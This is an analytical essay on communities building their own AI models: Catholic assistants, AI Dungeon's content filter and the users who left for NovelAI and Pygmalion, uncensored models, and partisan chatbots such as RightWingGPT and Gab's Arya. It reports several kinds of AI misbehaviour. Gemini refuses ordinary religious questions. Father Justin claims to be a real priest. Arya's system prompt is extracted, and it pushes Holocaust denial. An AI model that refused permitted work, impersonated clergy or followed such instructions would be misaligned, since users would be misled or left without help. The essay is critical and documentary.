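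Longbeard keeps the collection through all these changes and runs its own tests before adopting a new model, but it has depended heavily on its suppliers. When publicity crashed the service in 2023, an adviser, Father Philip Larrey, contacted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and the service was running again the next day. Sanders doubts that the company would exist without that call, and few religious communities could count on the same help.

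Longbeard tried fine-tuning but abandoned it because the results were unreliable on unusual questions. A much smaller project had a similar problem. *scholastic llm sft v2*, the Hugging Face description page for a Catholic model fine-tuned from the open-weight Qwen2.5 7B, says that the model learned the format of Catholic citations but confidently cites numbered paragraphs of the Catechism that often don't contain what it claims. Its score on an automatic test rose by 49 points, but the test had only ten questions and checked keywords and structure, not whether the theology was right. Fine-tuning worked well for Persian politeness, where the goal was a manner of speaking, but an assistant that cites doctrine needs access to the actual text when it answers.

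Sanders now wants a model trained from scratch, called Ephrem, because he doesn't think a company's existing model can ever be fully aligned with Church teaching. The second version was small, with 3 billion parameters, and struggled with reasoning and with languages other than English. To improve these abilities, Longbeard has to add general text from outside the Catholic tradition, then train the model to take its answers from the Catholic material. This brings back outside influences, though Longbeard can choose them more carefully. Sanders had hoped to train a third version by the end of the year he gave the interview. ThePrint's *New AI platform for Catholics will answer spiritual questions, offer readings* (2026) gives 2027 as the launch date.

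### Does the adapted assistant give better answers?

Ang compared Magisterium AI with ChatGPT, Gemini and Truthly, another Catholic app, on three difficult questions in January 2025. The table gives his judgements.

| Question | Magisterium AI | ChatGPT | Truthly | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can Pope Francis's remark that all religions are paths to God fit earlier teaching? | Good | Less good | Similar, but wrongly doubted the quotation | Declined |
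| How can Aquinas and the Catechism both be right about the death penalty? | Good, best structured | Comparable | Comparable | Declined |
| Can a priest who isn't a bishop ordain? | Good, but thinly sourced | Too categorical, historically wrong | Fairly good, no sources | About as good as Magisterium AI |

Ang used only three questions and graded the answers himself, knowing which system had written each. He thanks Longbeard for confidential documents and Sanders for comments on an earlier version of the article, though he declares no conflict of interest. However, he also criticises the product at length.

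Gemini's refusals suggest that a company's defaults can keep an assistant from answering ordinary religious questions. Gemini declined the two questions that mentioned Pope Francis, then a living head of state, but answered the third, which mentioned only popes who died centuries ago. That may be why it declined them, but Ang doesn't investigate the reason.

More importantly, Ang's questions quoted the texts in conflict, so ChatGPT already had the main passages. On the death penalty, it did about as well as Magisterium AI. On the pope's remark, the excerpts Ang prints from the two answers reach nearly the same conclusion, though he preferred Magisterium AI's answer. The results suggest that a general model may need little further adaptation to explain the right texts once it has them. Magisterium AI is most useful to someone who doesn't know which texts to look for. General assistants that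 search the web can now help find those texts too, and all of Ang's comparisons predate the current models.

Sanders says he would return to a closed commercial model "in a heartbeat" if it did much better on Longbeard's in-house tests of fidelity to Catholic teaching. He says Ephrem's second version scored 50% better on these tests than the next comparable model. Longbeard wrote the tests, trained the model and reported the score, so the figure needs independent confirmation. He also says the Chinese model DeepSeek came first on another group's test of Protestant belief, a few percentage points ahead of Grok and Gemini, so a high score on such a test evidently doesn't require a religious developer. Longbeard nevertheless avoids Chinese models, partly from concern about built-in censorship.

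A fair comparison would test the same base model with and without Longbeard's collection, alongside a leading general assistant with web search. Theologians who disagree with one another should grade the answers without knowing which system wrote them. They should also judge whether each citation supports the sentence attached to it, since users rely on that.

In November 2026 Sanders called for the Vatican's new commission on AI to help create an authoritative benchmark, using Catholic scholars and universities around the world (Shiner, 2026, *Catholic AI leader likes new tech's chances to serve evangelization*). That would be better than letting each company grade itself. But someone would have to write the expected answer about women deacons, and if the test marked only one answer as correct, software companies would have a reason to treat the dispute as closed. The test therefore has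 to allow full marks for saying that the question is open.

### Father Justin

Catholic Answers, a lay-run organisation in California that explains and defends the faith, launched a chatbot called Father Justin in April 2024. Users spoke to an animated priest, who replied aloud. The organisation's IT director said in the launch announcement, quoted by America (2024), that the character conveyed an "authoritative yet approachable" manner. The director was also confident that users wouldn't mistake the chatbot for a human.

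Some of its answers were wrong. Futurism reports that it claimed to be real and told one user that a baby could be baptised in Gatorade, though Catholic baptism requires water. Yet a writer for The Lamp who set out to provoke it found that it easily handled questions about papal heresy and the Second Vatican Council. These errors alone don't explain why Catholics objected so strongly.

The larger error was the claim that the animated character was a priest. In Catholic teaching, a priest can forgive sins in confession because he is ordained, not because he knows theology. A chatbot can therefore recite the words of absolution perfectly without absolving anyone, but a person who believes otherwise may think their confession is complete. People may also follow a priest's informal advice because they trust his office and training, and because he answers to a bishop. Presenting the character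 as a priest invited the same trust, although it had no such office, training or oversight.

The president of Catholic Answers, Check (2024), quickly announced in *Just “Justin” for Now* that the character would lose his title and that a lay figure would replace him. He explained that the organisation had chosen a priest to convey "knowledge and authority" and to show respect for the clergy, and admitted that nobody had expected a user to seek absolution from a computer graphic. The request may not have been sincere, since The Lamp reported that many early users were testing the bot, but a public product also has to handle sincere requests.

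Removing the assistant's clerical collar was the right decision. It ended the false claim to be a priest with almost no drawback, but it didn't correct any facts, since recommending Gatorade for a baptism is just as wrong coming from a layman. Better sources and testing can reduce wrong answers, but the assistant has to be designed not to present itself as a priest.

### What standing Magisterium AI has in the Church

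Magisterium AI avoids Father Justin's mistake. When the podcast's host asked whether he could confess to it, it told him to go to a priest. Catholic Stand's *“Magisterium” is a Library and a Catholic ChatGPT* reports that Sanders prefers to think of it as a librarian and resists making it sound like a priest. The name still suggests an official voice, as does the company's app-store description, which promises a "faithful response" drawn from authentic Church teaching.

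Clergy advise the company. Father David Nazar, then rector of the Pontifical Oriental Institute in Rome, chaired its scholarly advisory committee, according to Crux's *New ‘Magisterium AI’ adds ecclesial twist to artificial intelligence*. Larrey has also sat on an advisory board. Boston College's *The Catholic Church and AI*, an interview with him, introduces the product as "an authorized online evangelization tool", but the phrase is the interviewer's and doesn't establish formal approval. Priests' advice is valuable, but it isn't the same as a bishop's judgement that the answers are sound. A bishop would find it hard to approve a chatbot as he would a book, by reading it first, because the chatbot writes a new answer every time and Longbeard can replace the underlying model.

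The Vatican has been friendly but cautious. In May 2026 Pope Leo XIV approved a commission that brings together seven Vatican bodies to share information and draft policy on AI. The commission's president, Cardinal Michael Czerny, says that it would be wrong to demonise the technology, but that technologies bear the mark of their developers (Shiner, 2026, *Catholic AI*). He spoke after a forum for Catholic AI builders that Sanders founded and a pontifical university in Rome hosts. Longbeard is a longtime sponsor of Crux, which published both articles, so Crux's reports on the company deserve some caution.

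Sanders uses a similar argument against relying on secular companies: "Whoever owns a system decides what it will and won't say." That is also true of Longbeard. The firm, which had 22 employees at the time of the podcast, chooses the documents, tests and base model for a tool that people in most countries have used. It also plans to earn money by recommending publishers' books and videos alongside its answers, which would give it a commercial interest in what Catholics read next. AP's *Pope Calls for Robust Regulation of AI in Manifesto* (2026) reports that the pope's encyclical on AI, *Magnifica Humanitas*, objects to a few people determining an AI's morality. The pope was criticising the large technology companies, but a Catholic company could concentrate the same power on a smaller scale.

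It would help if Longbeard published its list of sources and its test results, and labelled each citation as binding teaching, ordinary teaching or a scholar's opinion. Users can already suggest documents, but an outside board that could make the company correct an answer would be a stronger check. Te Hiku's language specialists have that kind of power over their speech recogniser.

### Advice to people in distress

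Mistakes matter most when someone asks for help with their own life. Mint's *Pope Leo warns Silicon Valley is building new Tower of Babel* (2026) summarises the encyclical's warning that vulnerable people who turn to chatbots for spiritual guidance may mistake simulated care for a real relationship. Ang asked GPT-4o, a general model, to speak as Jesus and told it he felt Jesus was absent from his life. It replied, "I have never left your side," and later said it loved him deeply. A lonely person might find these replies comforting, but they have no more authority than Father Justin's absolution.

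Longbeard's plans go some way towards this kind of intimacy. Sanders describes Ephrem as a "saint in your pocket" that would suggest prayers, readings and habits, a much bigger role than a librarian's. He hopes that people will eventually run it at home as a personal assistant. He worries about the one answer in a hundred that goes badly wrong, and said in the podcast that Longbeard was working on a second model to score every answer and flag problems for staff. This would help improve the system, but the review might come too late for the person who received the answer.

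Companies that make general-purpose chatbots are also asking religious people for advice. Forbes Croatia reports that in March 2026 Anthropic invited 15 Christian leaders to its San Francisco office to discuss how chatbots should handle personal questions, including questions about relationships, faith and self-harm. Such meetings could improve a model that far more believers use than use any Catholic app, though the company decides what to do with the advice.

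An assistant that draws on faithful sources can still give an unsafe answer. Suppose a woman writes that her husband hits her and asks whether the Church allows her to leave. A search for Catholic teaching on marriage will find many authentic texts that say marriage is for life. Canon law also lets a spouse leave when the other puts them in serious danger, but the search may miss that rule, and an accurate summary of the other texts could persuade her to stay. The assistant should first tell her that she may leave and where to get help, and discuss theology only once she is safe. None of Ang's three test questions involved a person in trouble, and a religious assistant needs to pass many tests that do before anyone offers it as a guide.

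## Users who left AI Dungeon and Character.AI over content rules

Many players of AI Dungeon, a text adventure game, wanted fewer rules, whereas the Catholics who built Magisterium AI wanted an assistant that followed more rules than ChatGPT does. In April 2021 AI Dungeon's makers began to block some stories under pressure from OpenAI, which supplied the model, and within days people were starting a rival service around a model that anyone could download. Something similar happened in the winter of 2022–23 at Character.AI, a site where people talk with invented characters.

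### How AI Dungeon got its filter

In December 2019, the Utah startup Latitude launched AI Dungeon, a game in which the player types an action and a language model writes what happens next. The first version ran on a model that OpenAI had released openly. In July 2020 Latitude added GPT-3, a much better model that OpenAI ran on its own computers and sold access to. According to Wired's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021), OpenAI presented the game as an example of what its technology could do, and exempted Latitude from the filters that most customers had to use.

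AI Dungeon wrote sex scenes fluently, sometimes when nobody had asked for one. Players who tried to mount a dragon and fly away could get a sex scene instead. From the early months, players also warned that the model sometimes wrote children into sexual scenes. Latitude added an optional safe mode and banned players it caught producing such material. But Utah Business' *Latitude Games' AI Dungeon was changing the face of AI-generated content* reports that in February 2021 Latitude's chief executive, Nick Walton, was still saying he would rather help players avoid unwanted content than clamp down on it.

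OpenAI and Latitude give different accounts of who alerted whom. OpenAI told Wired that its new monitoring system found players prompting sexual stories about children, and that it asked Latitude to act immediately. Latitude writes in *OpenAI and Filters* that it noticed such stories among those that players had published, and took the matter to OpenAI. Both say that OpenAI then forbade the content and that Latitude supported the ban. Latitude says it had to choose between writing its own filter very quickly and adopting OpenAI's, which also blocked sex between adults and fantasy violence. It wrote its own, because "The risk of getting shut down was real."

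### Wrong flags and private stories

Latitude switched the filter on in late April without telling anyone. Players' stories stopped with a message that the AI didn't know what to say, and the company didn't explain why until the next day. Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* (2021) describes the first version as a blocklist of words, which would explain many of its mistakes, such as a warning triggered by the phrase "8-year-old laptop". In Vice's *Text Adventure Game Community In Chaos Over Moderators Reading Their Erotica*, one player describes the filter flagging a story about a ballerina with a twisted ankle, and another story in which a mother couldn't hug her children goodbye before work. Other players posted scenes that the filter should have stopped but didn't.

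If Latitude's software flagged a story by mistake, a staff member could end up reading it. The company told players that moderators would stop reading if they found the flag was wrong, but might read the player's other stories if they found it was correct. Walton said this happened in very few cases. The software also banned some accounts automatically, sometimes wrongly.

Some banned players hadn't written the offending text. Community members found unsafe material in the stories Latitude had used to fine-tune its model. Latitude removed the material and trained a new model, then concluded that OpenAI's base model had also learned from unsafe text. The model could therefore add forbidden content to a story by itself, and the player might lose their account for it. Latitude had an obvious interest in sharing the blame and published this explanation after changing suppliers, but Wired and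 Techdirt also report that the model produced sexual content unprompted.

Two leaks made the privacy complaint much stronger. In mid-April a security researcher used a flaw in the game to download several hundred thousand stories, and found sexually explicit words in 31% of a sample of 188,000. Latitude fixed the flaw but admits in its *2021 API Vulnerability* that it took too long to tell players.

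On 27 May, Latitude learned that somebody had posted around 100 story excerpts on the message board 4chan. Latitude's *Taskup Data Incident* traces them to a contractor who was labelling text for one of OpenAI's vendors, to help OpenAI detect sexual content about children. Enforcing the rule had therefore exposed private writing, and according to Latitude, OpenAI had passed on the stories without Latitude's knowledge or permission. OpenAI also required Latitude to get approval for its public statements, which further delayed Latitude in informing its customers.

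Few players disputed the ban on underage content. On the day the filter appeared, one wrote on the chat service Discord that almost everyone could accept such a ban, but that this kind of censorship tends to expand. Another player, who had been sexually abused as a child, had used the game to work through the abuse because it let them pause or edit a scene. They told Vice that the change felt like discovering a hidden camera in the bedroom. Some people rejected the ban itself, including commenters on Techdirt's article who argued that invented text harms no real child. They seem to have been a minority, though people who wanted the banned content had good reason to complain about privacy instead.

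In the backlash, AI Dungeon's rating in Google's app store, once as high as 4.8, fell to 2.6, and volunteers closed an unofficial Discord server for a while so that its moderators could sleep. In August 2021 Latitude stopped having staff read private stories. It also agreed with OpenAI to send requests that tripped OpenAI's filter to Latitude's own slower models instead of stopping the game. The ban remained, but most of the wrongful blocking stopped. Latitude could have avoided much of the backlash by starting with this arrangement, if OpenAI had given it the time.

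### NovelAI and the price of leaving

NovelAI's founders had a working prototype within two days of joining forces, according to CoreWeave, the company that rents them computers. The prototype used GPT-Neo, an open model from the research group EleutherAI. More than 6,000 people joined NovelAI's Discord server in a few days, before there was anything to test, and the public beta opened on 16 June 2021. By CoreWeave's count, NovelAI soon had 40,000 registered users and over 10,000 subscribers. According to Wired, AI Dungeon had more than 20,000 players a day that spring, so if most of NovelAI's users came from AI Dungeon, this was a serious loss for Latitude.

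Users who moved to NovelAI got a much weaker model. Sigurd, which NovelAI released on the day the beta opened, had 6 billion parameters, compared with 175 billion for the largest GPT-3 model. Writers could put up with this because they were already editing the text and could reject a bad continuation.

In return they got more privacy. According to NovelAI's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the user's browser encrypts each story before NovelAI stores it, so staff can't read the saved copy. A user who forgets the password loses the stories permanently. But the model can't continue encrypted text, so each request sends part of the story to the server unencrypted. NovelAI promises not to store or log those parts. Users have to trust that promise, just as AI Dungeon's players once trusted that nobody was reading their stories, although NovelAI holds much less that could leak. A subscription costs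 $10 to $25 a month after a free trial of 50 text actions.

NovelAI also found it hard to stay independent of larger developers. It had built its own text models, but after Meta released Llama 3 70B, NovelAI's *Good Things Come in Threes* (2024) announced that adapting Meta's model made more sense than continuing with in-house ones. Llama 3 had already been trained on 15 trillion tokens (pieces of text about the size of a short word), and NovelAI planned to add 400 to 500 billion from its own collection. In autumn 2025 it also began to offer GLM-4.6, a Chinese model, without fine-tuning it, and warned that the model might sometimes behave in undesirable ways. The makers of PROMPTS, the message service for African mothers, had the same experience when commercial models overtook theirs in Swahili. However, the supplier of a downloaded model cannot later demand a new filter, as OpenAI did with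 Latitude.

### Character.AI and the Pygmalion volunteers

Noam Shazeer and Daniel de Freitas, who had developed the chatbot LaMDA at Google, opened Character.AI to the public in September 2022. Users create characters by describing their personalities and publish them for others to talk to. The company banned pornographic content and used a filter to block it. Users complained that the filter also interrupted ordinary romance and fight scenes and made the characters dull, but the company refused to remove it.

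Some of these users started a volunteer project, Pygmalion, and released a chat model in January 2023. Like Sigurd, it was adapted from EleutherAI's GPT-J. Pygmalion described the model as a proof of concept and said it was fine-tuned on 56 megabytes of dialogue, some of it partly machine-written.

A user who ran Pygmalion at home had no filter and no subscription, and no company could see the conversation. But the model's 6 billion parameters, at two bytes each, took up 12 gigabytes of memory, more than most home graphics cards had. People without a large enough card could rent or borrow a machine, but they gave up some privacy and had to follow the owner's rules. The model could also process only about 1,500 words of conversation at a time, so its replies soon stopped reflecting how a long story had begun. Character.AI was free, ran on any phone and had a stronger model, so it was probably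 still the better choice for most people who merely found the filter irritating.

### Harm to minors

In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in Florida. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had killed himself that February after months of conversations with one of its characters. She alleged that the conversations were sexual as well as emotional and that the company had failed to protect him. Families in Texas, Colorado and New York also sued, with claims about sexual content, self-harm and a second death. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google, which had licensed its technology and rehired its founders, agreed to settle with the families, so no court decided whether the chatbot had caused either death.

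Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November. Until then, it limited them to two hours a day. It also introduced age checks. Afterwards, teenagers could use a more structured form of interactive story.

This record is the strongest reason for platform rules. A company that runs a service can estimate a user's age, limit hours of use, and watch for signs of danger, and it can be sued if it does none of this. Pygmalion's description included a warning that the model was unsuitable for minors, but a downloaded file can't check who is using it. Encryption also makes children harder to protect, because a company that can't read saved stories can't check them for signs that a child is in trouble.

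But Character.AI's filter was already in place during the conversations that the families complained of, so if their claims are right, it annoyed adults without protecting children. The company didn't bar minors from open-ended chat until a year after Garcia sued. Restricting who could use the service would have mattered more than forbidding more kinds of scenes, though adults would have lost some privacy by having to prove they were adults.

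### Who should decide what a model refuses

Eric Hartford, a software engineer who publishes altered versions of open-weight models, turned complaints like these into a general argument in his essay *Uncensored Models* (May 2023). Many openly released chatbots at the time were trained on ChatGPT's answers and picked up its refusals along with its knowledge. Hartford objected that this spread OpenAI's outlook, which he considered American and politically liberal, to people who had never chosen it. He argued that every culture, and every faction within a country, should be able to have its own model, and gave Democrats, Republicans, Christians and Muslims as examples.

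Hartford also argued that a novelist may need a villain who does terrible things, and that the owner of a computer should decide what it does, as the owner of a car or a knife does. He added that a group that wants to add its own values needs a model to which nobody else has added theirs. He accepted that a popular public chatbot should refuse dangerous questions, since he was mainly defending models that people run for themselves.

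The cases in the earlier sections give him some support. Longbeard, the company behind Magisterium AI, tried a Google model that refused to answer questions about Church teaching. Latitude still gets refusals that come from its supplier, and apparently can't always prevent them. When a story breaks off with an apology from the AI, the cause is the model's "censored training data," according to Latitude's *What are the AI Safety Settings?*, which advises players to try again or add an instruction.

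Hartford's claim that a group has to begin with an unrestricted model is weaker. Longbeard and the makers of ASHABot both built their systems on ordinary commercial models, and a model that doesn't refuse requests still reflects the values of its original training text. Many of the groups he names would presumably want more restrictions than OpenAI imposes, for instance on blasphemy or sexual content.

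The comparison with a knife also leaves out the people whom a machine's output helps to defraud or threaten. Its owner has no authority over them, and even car owners need licences and must obey speed limits. When The New York Times covered the dispute in July 2023, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni called the concern about such chatbots legitimate because they would say anything, but he left the remedy open in a society that values free speech. Researchers can measure how much altering a model weakens its safeguards, but deciding who may accept the risk is a political question.

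Hartford has good reason to say that OpenAI has no special standing to decide what a Muslim novelist in Indonesia may write. But it doesn't follow that he has the standing to decide for everyone else that a model should have no restrictions. A congregation or an association could choose rules for its members and be accountable to them, but anyone can download a file from a public website, whether or not they belong to a group or intend to add any values. Hartford's later Dolphin models come with sensible advice to add safeguards before offering them as a public service, though anyone can ignore it.

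### The rules the services adopted

AI Dungeon is still running in 2026, and Latitude no longer depends on a single supplier. In *How does content moderation work?*, Latitude promises never to moderate unpublished single-player stories, except that the AI may not write anything that promotes or glorifies the sexual exploitation of children. The software prepares several continuations, so if one fails the check, it can show another. Players face no penalty for hitting the limit, and Latitude promises that people never review such cases. But when a player clicks past a mistaken warning, the story is sent anonymously for review to improve the filter. Latitude doesn't explain there whether a person or a program does this review, though it should after what happened in 2021.

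Published work has many more rules. Latitude's *AI Dungeon Community Guidelines* sort it into four age ratings, with examples for each, and only the last allows pornography between consenting adults. The *Voyage Community Guidelines* ban publishing any explicit sexual content on Voyage, Latitude's newer platform.

For its fifth anniversary in June 2026, NovelAI recalled its founding idea that people should write "without limits and with privacy in mind" (NovelAI, 2026). It too has become stricter about what people show one another. Staff check every image before it appears in Explore, its public gallery, where NovelAI bans sexual content and the names of artists and copyrighted characters.

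| Service | Private work | Shared work |
|---|---|---|
| AI Dungeon | One limit on the AI, no penalties | Four age ratings; adult pornography allowed in the highest |
| Voyage | Same limit as AI Dungeon | No explicit sexual content |
| NovelAI | Staff can't read saved stories | Image gallery only; staff check every post; no sexual content |

Both rivals now leave private writing largely alone and police what others will see, which is close to what many players asked for in 2021. Pygmalion's volunteers later adapted Meta's Llama models as well. Their project gives away its model files, so it has little to police, and each person who runs a model sets the rules.

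### What the departing users had in common

People who left AI Dungeon had used it for very different things. One player had written more than a million words with it, including poetry, parodies and erotica. Another was exploring sexual fantasies that his wife didn't share. They had no common view of what a good story contains.

The users who left shared values as well as a dislike of filters. Most seem to have believed that private writing should stay private, that fiction may deal with ugly subjects, and that nobody should lose an account over words the machine wrote. Writers held these beliefs long before AI. But these values mostly limit what others may do to a writer, and give a developer little idea of how the model should write. Hula speakers can reject a sentence as bad Hula, and a Catholic can call an answer bad theology, but former AI Dungeon players have no similar standard for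 calling a story wrong. So NovelAI gives each subscriber settings for steering the model, which suits people who want to follow their own taste.

NovelAI's subscribers also have little say as a group. They can suggest books for the training collection, but the staff decide what to include and don't plan to publish the collection. Subscribers also can't run models they have fine-tuned themselves on the service. They are more like customers than a community that governs its own system. The Pygmalion volunteers came closer to being such a community, since they assembled the data and built the model themselves. NovelAI subscribers who dislike the company's next decision can export their stories and leave, as many AI Dungeon users did in 2021, but this protects them only while someone else offers a model worth moving to.

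## Chatbots built to express a political outlook

Eric Hartford listed political factions among the groups that should be able to have their own model. Three months before Hartford's essay, David Rozado, a computer science researcher in New Zealand, built a partisan chatbot to show how cheaply anyone could make one, although he thought such chatbots would do harm.

Rozado started from a complaint about ChatGPT's political leanings. In January 2023 he gave it 15 political questionnaires, which ask about issues such as taxes, abortion and drugs and place the respondent on a political map. Fourteen classed its answers as left-leaning and one as moderate, according to *Danger in the Machine* (Rozado, 2023), his report for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank. ChatGPT opposed the death penalty and favoured higher taxes on the wealthy, but it usually claimed to have no political views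 when he asked.

### RightWingGPT

Rozado designed RightWingGPT as roughly the mirror image of ChatGPT. Marginal Revolution's *RightWingGPT* (2023) quotes him explaining that the two would more or less overlap if you folded the political map along a diagonal. He meant the model to favour the traditional family, low taxes and a strong military, and to accept some loss of civil liberties in return for protection from crime and terrorism. Many conservatives would reject that last position. Rozado arrived at it by reversing ChatGPT's scores, without asking any group of conservatives what they believed.

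Rozado first collected 354 right-leaning answers to questions from 11 political tests, then added longer answers to open questions. The original post, quoted in the forum thread *The Crazy Years*, puts the number of longer answers at 489, while the later Manhattan Institute report puts it at 224. He edited the answers by hand and drew partly on conservative writers such as Thomas Sowell and Roger Scruton. Another OpenAI model reworded the examples to produce more, bringing the total to 5,282 question-and-answer pairs. Rozado then used OpenAI's paid service to fine-tune Davinci, a close relative of the model behind ChatGPT. The computing cost less than $300, including trials and testing but not counting his own labour.

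Political tests then consistently placed RightWingGPT to the right of centre. Rozado used different tests from those in the training data, but the model had still trained on hundreds of answers to very similar questions. The evidence about longer conversations is thinner, because it comes from a private demonstration for people he chose, all of whom agreed that the model leaned right. He never released this version to the public, and it sometimes gave misinformation, according to The New York Times as quoted in Slashdot's *Researcher Builds RightWingGPT to Highlight Potential Bias in AI Systems*.

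Political text doesn't always have this effect. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) describes fine-tuning several models on eight datasets, some political and some not. The type of dataset made no significant difference to the models' scores on the Political Compass, a popular questionnaire. This is compatible with Rozado's result, because his examples all answered political questions from the same side, and a dataset can be about politics without taking a side. A party that trained a model on transcripts of parliamentary debates might hardly change the model's politics.

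### Three answers to every question

Steve McIntosh, co-founder of the think tank the Institute for Cultural Evolution, read about RightWingGPT and proposed a model that would reduce polarisation. *How artificial intelligence can be used to reduce polarization* (Rozado and McIntosh) describes the resulting chatbot, which answers every question three times, from the left, from the right and from an "integrating" position. Each answer comes from a separate model. *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (Rozado, 2024) describes the training data, to which Rozado added synthetic answers written by GPT-3.5.

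| Model | Main sources | Pieces of text | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeftWingGPT | *The Atlantic*, *The New Yorker*, left-leaning authors | 34,434 | 7.6 million |
| RightWingGPT (new version) | *National Review*, *The American Conservative*, right-leaning authors | 31,848 | 6.8 million |
| DepolarizingGPT | The institute's publications and a book by McIntosh | 14,293 | 17.1 million |

Training the left and right models cost about $2,000 in total, according to a New York Times essay quoted in *How Chatbots became Political*. On the questionnaires, each model moved in the intended direction, and DepolarizingGPT ended up closer to the centre.

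Showing a reader the best case for each side is a good idea, and the three labels make the slant obvious. But the third answer also has an outlook, taken from one institute's philosophy, which holds that progressive, modernist and traditional values can be combined so that everybody gains something. On some questions, though, such as whether a state should execute a particular prisoner, one side has to lose. Rozado and McIntosh admit that some of the integrating answers fall short. The questionnaires also measured only the chatbot's position. To find out whether it reduces polarisation, the researchers would have to measure what its readers think of their opponents before and after using it.

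### How far the general models lean

People who build conservative chatbots argue that the large models already have a political outlook and that theirs merely add another. Rozado's 2024 study supports the first claim. He gave 11 questionnaires to 24 chatbots, ten times each. On the Political Compass, which runs from −10 to 10, they averaged −3.69 on economic questions, where negative scores are left-wing, and −4.19 on social questions, where negative scores are libertarian. Most of the other tests also placed them left of centre. The exception was the Nolan Test, which classed most of them as centrist.

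Critics of this method argue that forcing a chatbot to pick one of a few fixed answers reveals little about what it tells real users, and that its choice can change with the wording. Rozado replied that the results were consistent. When he repeated the tests with different introductory wording, a typical score varied by only about 8%. This is a good answer to the objection about wording, but the tests could still be consistently wrong. He accepts that the complaint about forced choices is more serious. GPT-4's responses were unusable about a third of the time, often because it said it had no political preferences. A user who got that reply would receive no left-wing opinion, but the testing software repeated the question after an unusable response, up to ten times.

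A score near the centre is also ambiguous, because a model that is hard-left on one question and hard-right on the next can get the same average as one that is moderate on both. The base models, which have not yet been trained for conversation, scored close to the centre, but their answers were often incoherent and their scores resembled those from random guessing. So Rozado could not say whether the lean comes from the original training text or from later training. The experiments by Bhatia and colleagues give some reason to suspect supervised fine-tuning.

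Newer studies using other methods mostly find a left lean too. The Manhattan Institute's *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) supplemented the questionnaires with three measures: whether a chatbot's wording resembled that of Republicans or Democrats in Congress, which policies it recommended, and how warmly it wrote about politicians on each side. Most chatbots also leaned left on these measures, to varying degrees. In May 2025, researchers from Stanford and Dartmouth published a study in which more than 10,000 Americans rated chatbots' answers to political questions. According to a July 2026 opinion piece in The New Republic, raters from both parties perceived nearly every major model as leaning left. Most chatbots also leaned left in The Washington Post's June 2026 test, though Google's Gemini presented both sides far more often than the others.

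Disputes are now mainly about what a perceived lean means. Sean Westwood, a political scientist, calls neutrality "a moving target". According to the Hoover Institution, he found that people's view of a model's slant depends on their own politics and on the topic. The New Republic, which is hostile to the conservative complaint, argues that some supposedly left-wing answers are just refusals to confirm a conspiracy theory. That is fair for questions about vaccines, but it doesn't explain why ChatGPT's answers favoured a minimum wage or opposed the death penalty, which are matters of political preference. The builders have a reasonable case that the defaults aren't neutral, but a much weaker one that companies planned the lean. Rozado himself says his results don't show that companies did so.

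Elon Musk's company xAI tried to correct the left lean of its chatbot, Grok. xAI ranked second for left-leaning answers among the eight companies in the Stanford and Dartmouth study. The New York Times put 41 political questions to several versions of Grok, according to The New Republic's *The Right's "Liberal Bias" Con Is Alive and Well*. Between May and July 2025, Grok's answers moved right on more than half of the questions, mostly those about the economy and government, and left on about a third, mostly those about social issues such as abortion. In July a user asked Grok about the biggest threat to Western civilisation, and it named misinformation. Musk called the response idiotic and promised to fix it in the morning. The next day Grok named falling birth rates. As xAI's owner, Musk decided what millions of people would read, a power that the builders of rival chatbots accuse OpenAI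 of having.

### Gab and the instructions to Arya

Gab, a far-right social network founded by Andrew Torba in 2016, has gone further than Rozado by offering partisan chatbots to the public. In January 2023 Torba urged fellow Christians to join what he called an AI arms race. He complained that every system he had tried showed a "liberal/globalist/talmudic/satanic worldview", using the name of a central Jewish text as an insult. He wanted a "based" AI (internet slang for defiantly holding one's opinions) with no hate-speech filters and with room for what he considered biblical truth, according to the Daily Dot's *'Based AI'*.

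Gab launched its chatbot platform a year later. Within weeks it offered 91 characters, including Adolf Hitler, Donald Trump and some left-wing figures who denounced Gab when asked about it. Users could also make their own. In February 2024 Gilbert reported in Wired, in *Gab’s Racist AI Chatbots Have Been Instructed to Deny the Holocaust*, that the default chatbot, Arya, had revealed its instructions when given prompts designed to extract them. The instructions told it to believe that "the Holocaust narrative is exaggerated", that climate change is a scam and that the 2020 American election was rigged. They also told it to accept the "great replacement", a conspiracy theory that elites are deliberately replacing white populations with immigrants.

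A chatbot can make up instructions when asked for them, so such a list isn't proof by itself, but Arya's answers matched it. Arya told Wired that Trump had won the 2020 election and that climate change was a scam. Gab's Hitler character denied the Holocaust. So did Tay, a general character described only as "sassy and offensive", which called the victims actors.

Torba didn't dispute the report. He told Wired that the platform was unbiased because it allowed various views, including ones that dispute mainstream accounts, and that people clearly wanted it. He claimed 100,000 new users a week, but when Wired asked for evidence, he replied that he was the chief executive and had given the number. Even if the figure is right, it doesn't show that Gab's users chose Arya's beliefs. The Daily Dot and Wired describe Torba's aims and instructions but mention no vote like those held by the Collective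 Intelligence Project's groups.

Wired couldn't establish which language model Gab used, but the reported instructions suggest that much of the political outlook came from a system prompt. The owner of 8kun, the message board where the QAnon conspiracy theory had flourished, was instead training an AI on the site's own posts, and its public answers were nearly incoherent.

Gab has continued to promote Arya as a partisan product. From July 2025 Arya answered users on X, and the Blue Square Alliance, which campaigns against antisemitism, says those replies often contained antisemitism and misinformation. Torba advertised Arya as the only model that consistently tested on the right. According to *A.I. Hall of Horrors*, a post by a supporter, deepd1ve, Gab has also used The Washington Post's questions for publicity. The post quotes an answer in which Arya defends the Electoral College, the American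 system for choosing a president, by arguing that a national popular vote would ignore smaller communities. That is a familiar conservative argument, and a chatbot that makes it openly does nothing worse than a newspaper columnist does.

### Opinions and false claims

Arya's defence of the Electoral College is a political opinion, while its denial of an election result is a factual claim. In his 2023 report, Rozado argues that a chatbot may state that vaccines don't cause autism, because evidence settles the matter, but shouldn't take sides on abortion or the death penalty, which evidence alone can't settle. A community that wants a partisan chatbot rejects his rule against taking sides, but it has no good reason to reject his view that a chatbot may state what the evidence has settled.

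By this standard, several claims in Arya's instructions were false. Nazi Germany and its collaborators murdered about six million Jews, and the evidence includes the perpetrators' own records. Joe Biden won the 2020 election. If two people disagree about whether a genocide happened, one of them is wrong. Torba's defence treats that disagreement like one over how to weigh liberty against equality, where neither person has to be mistaken.

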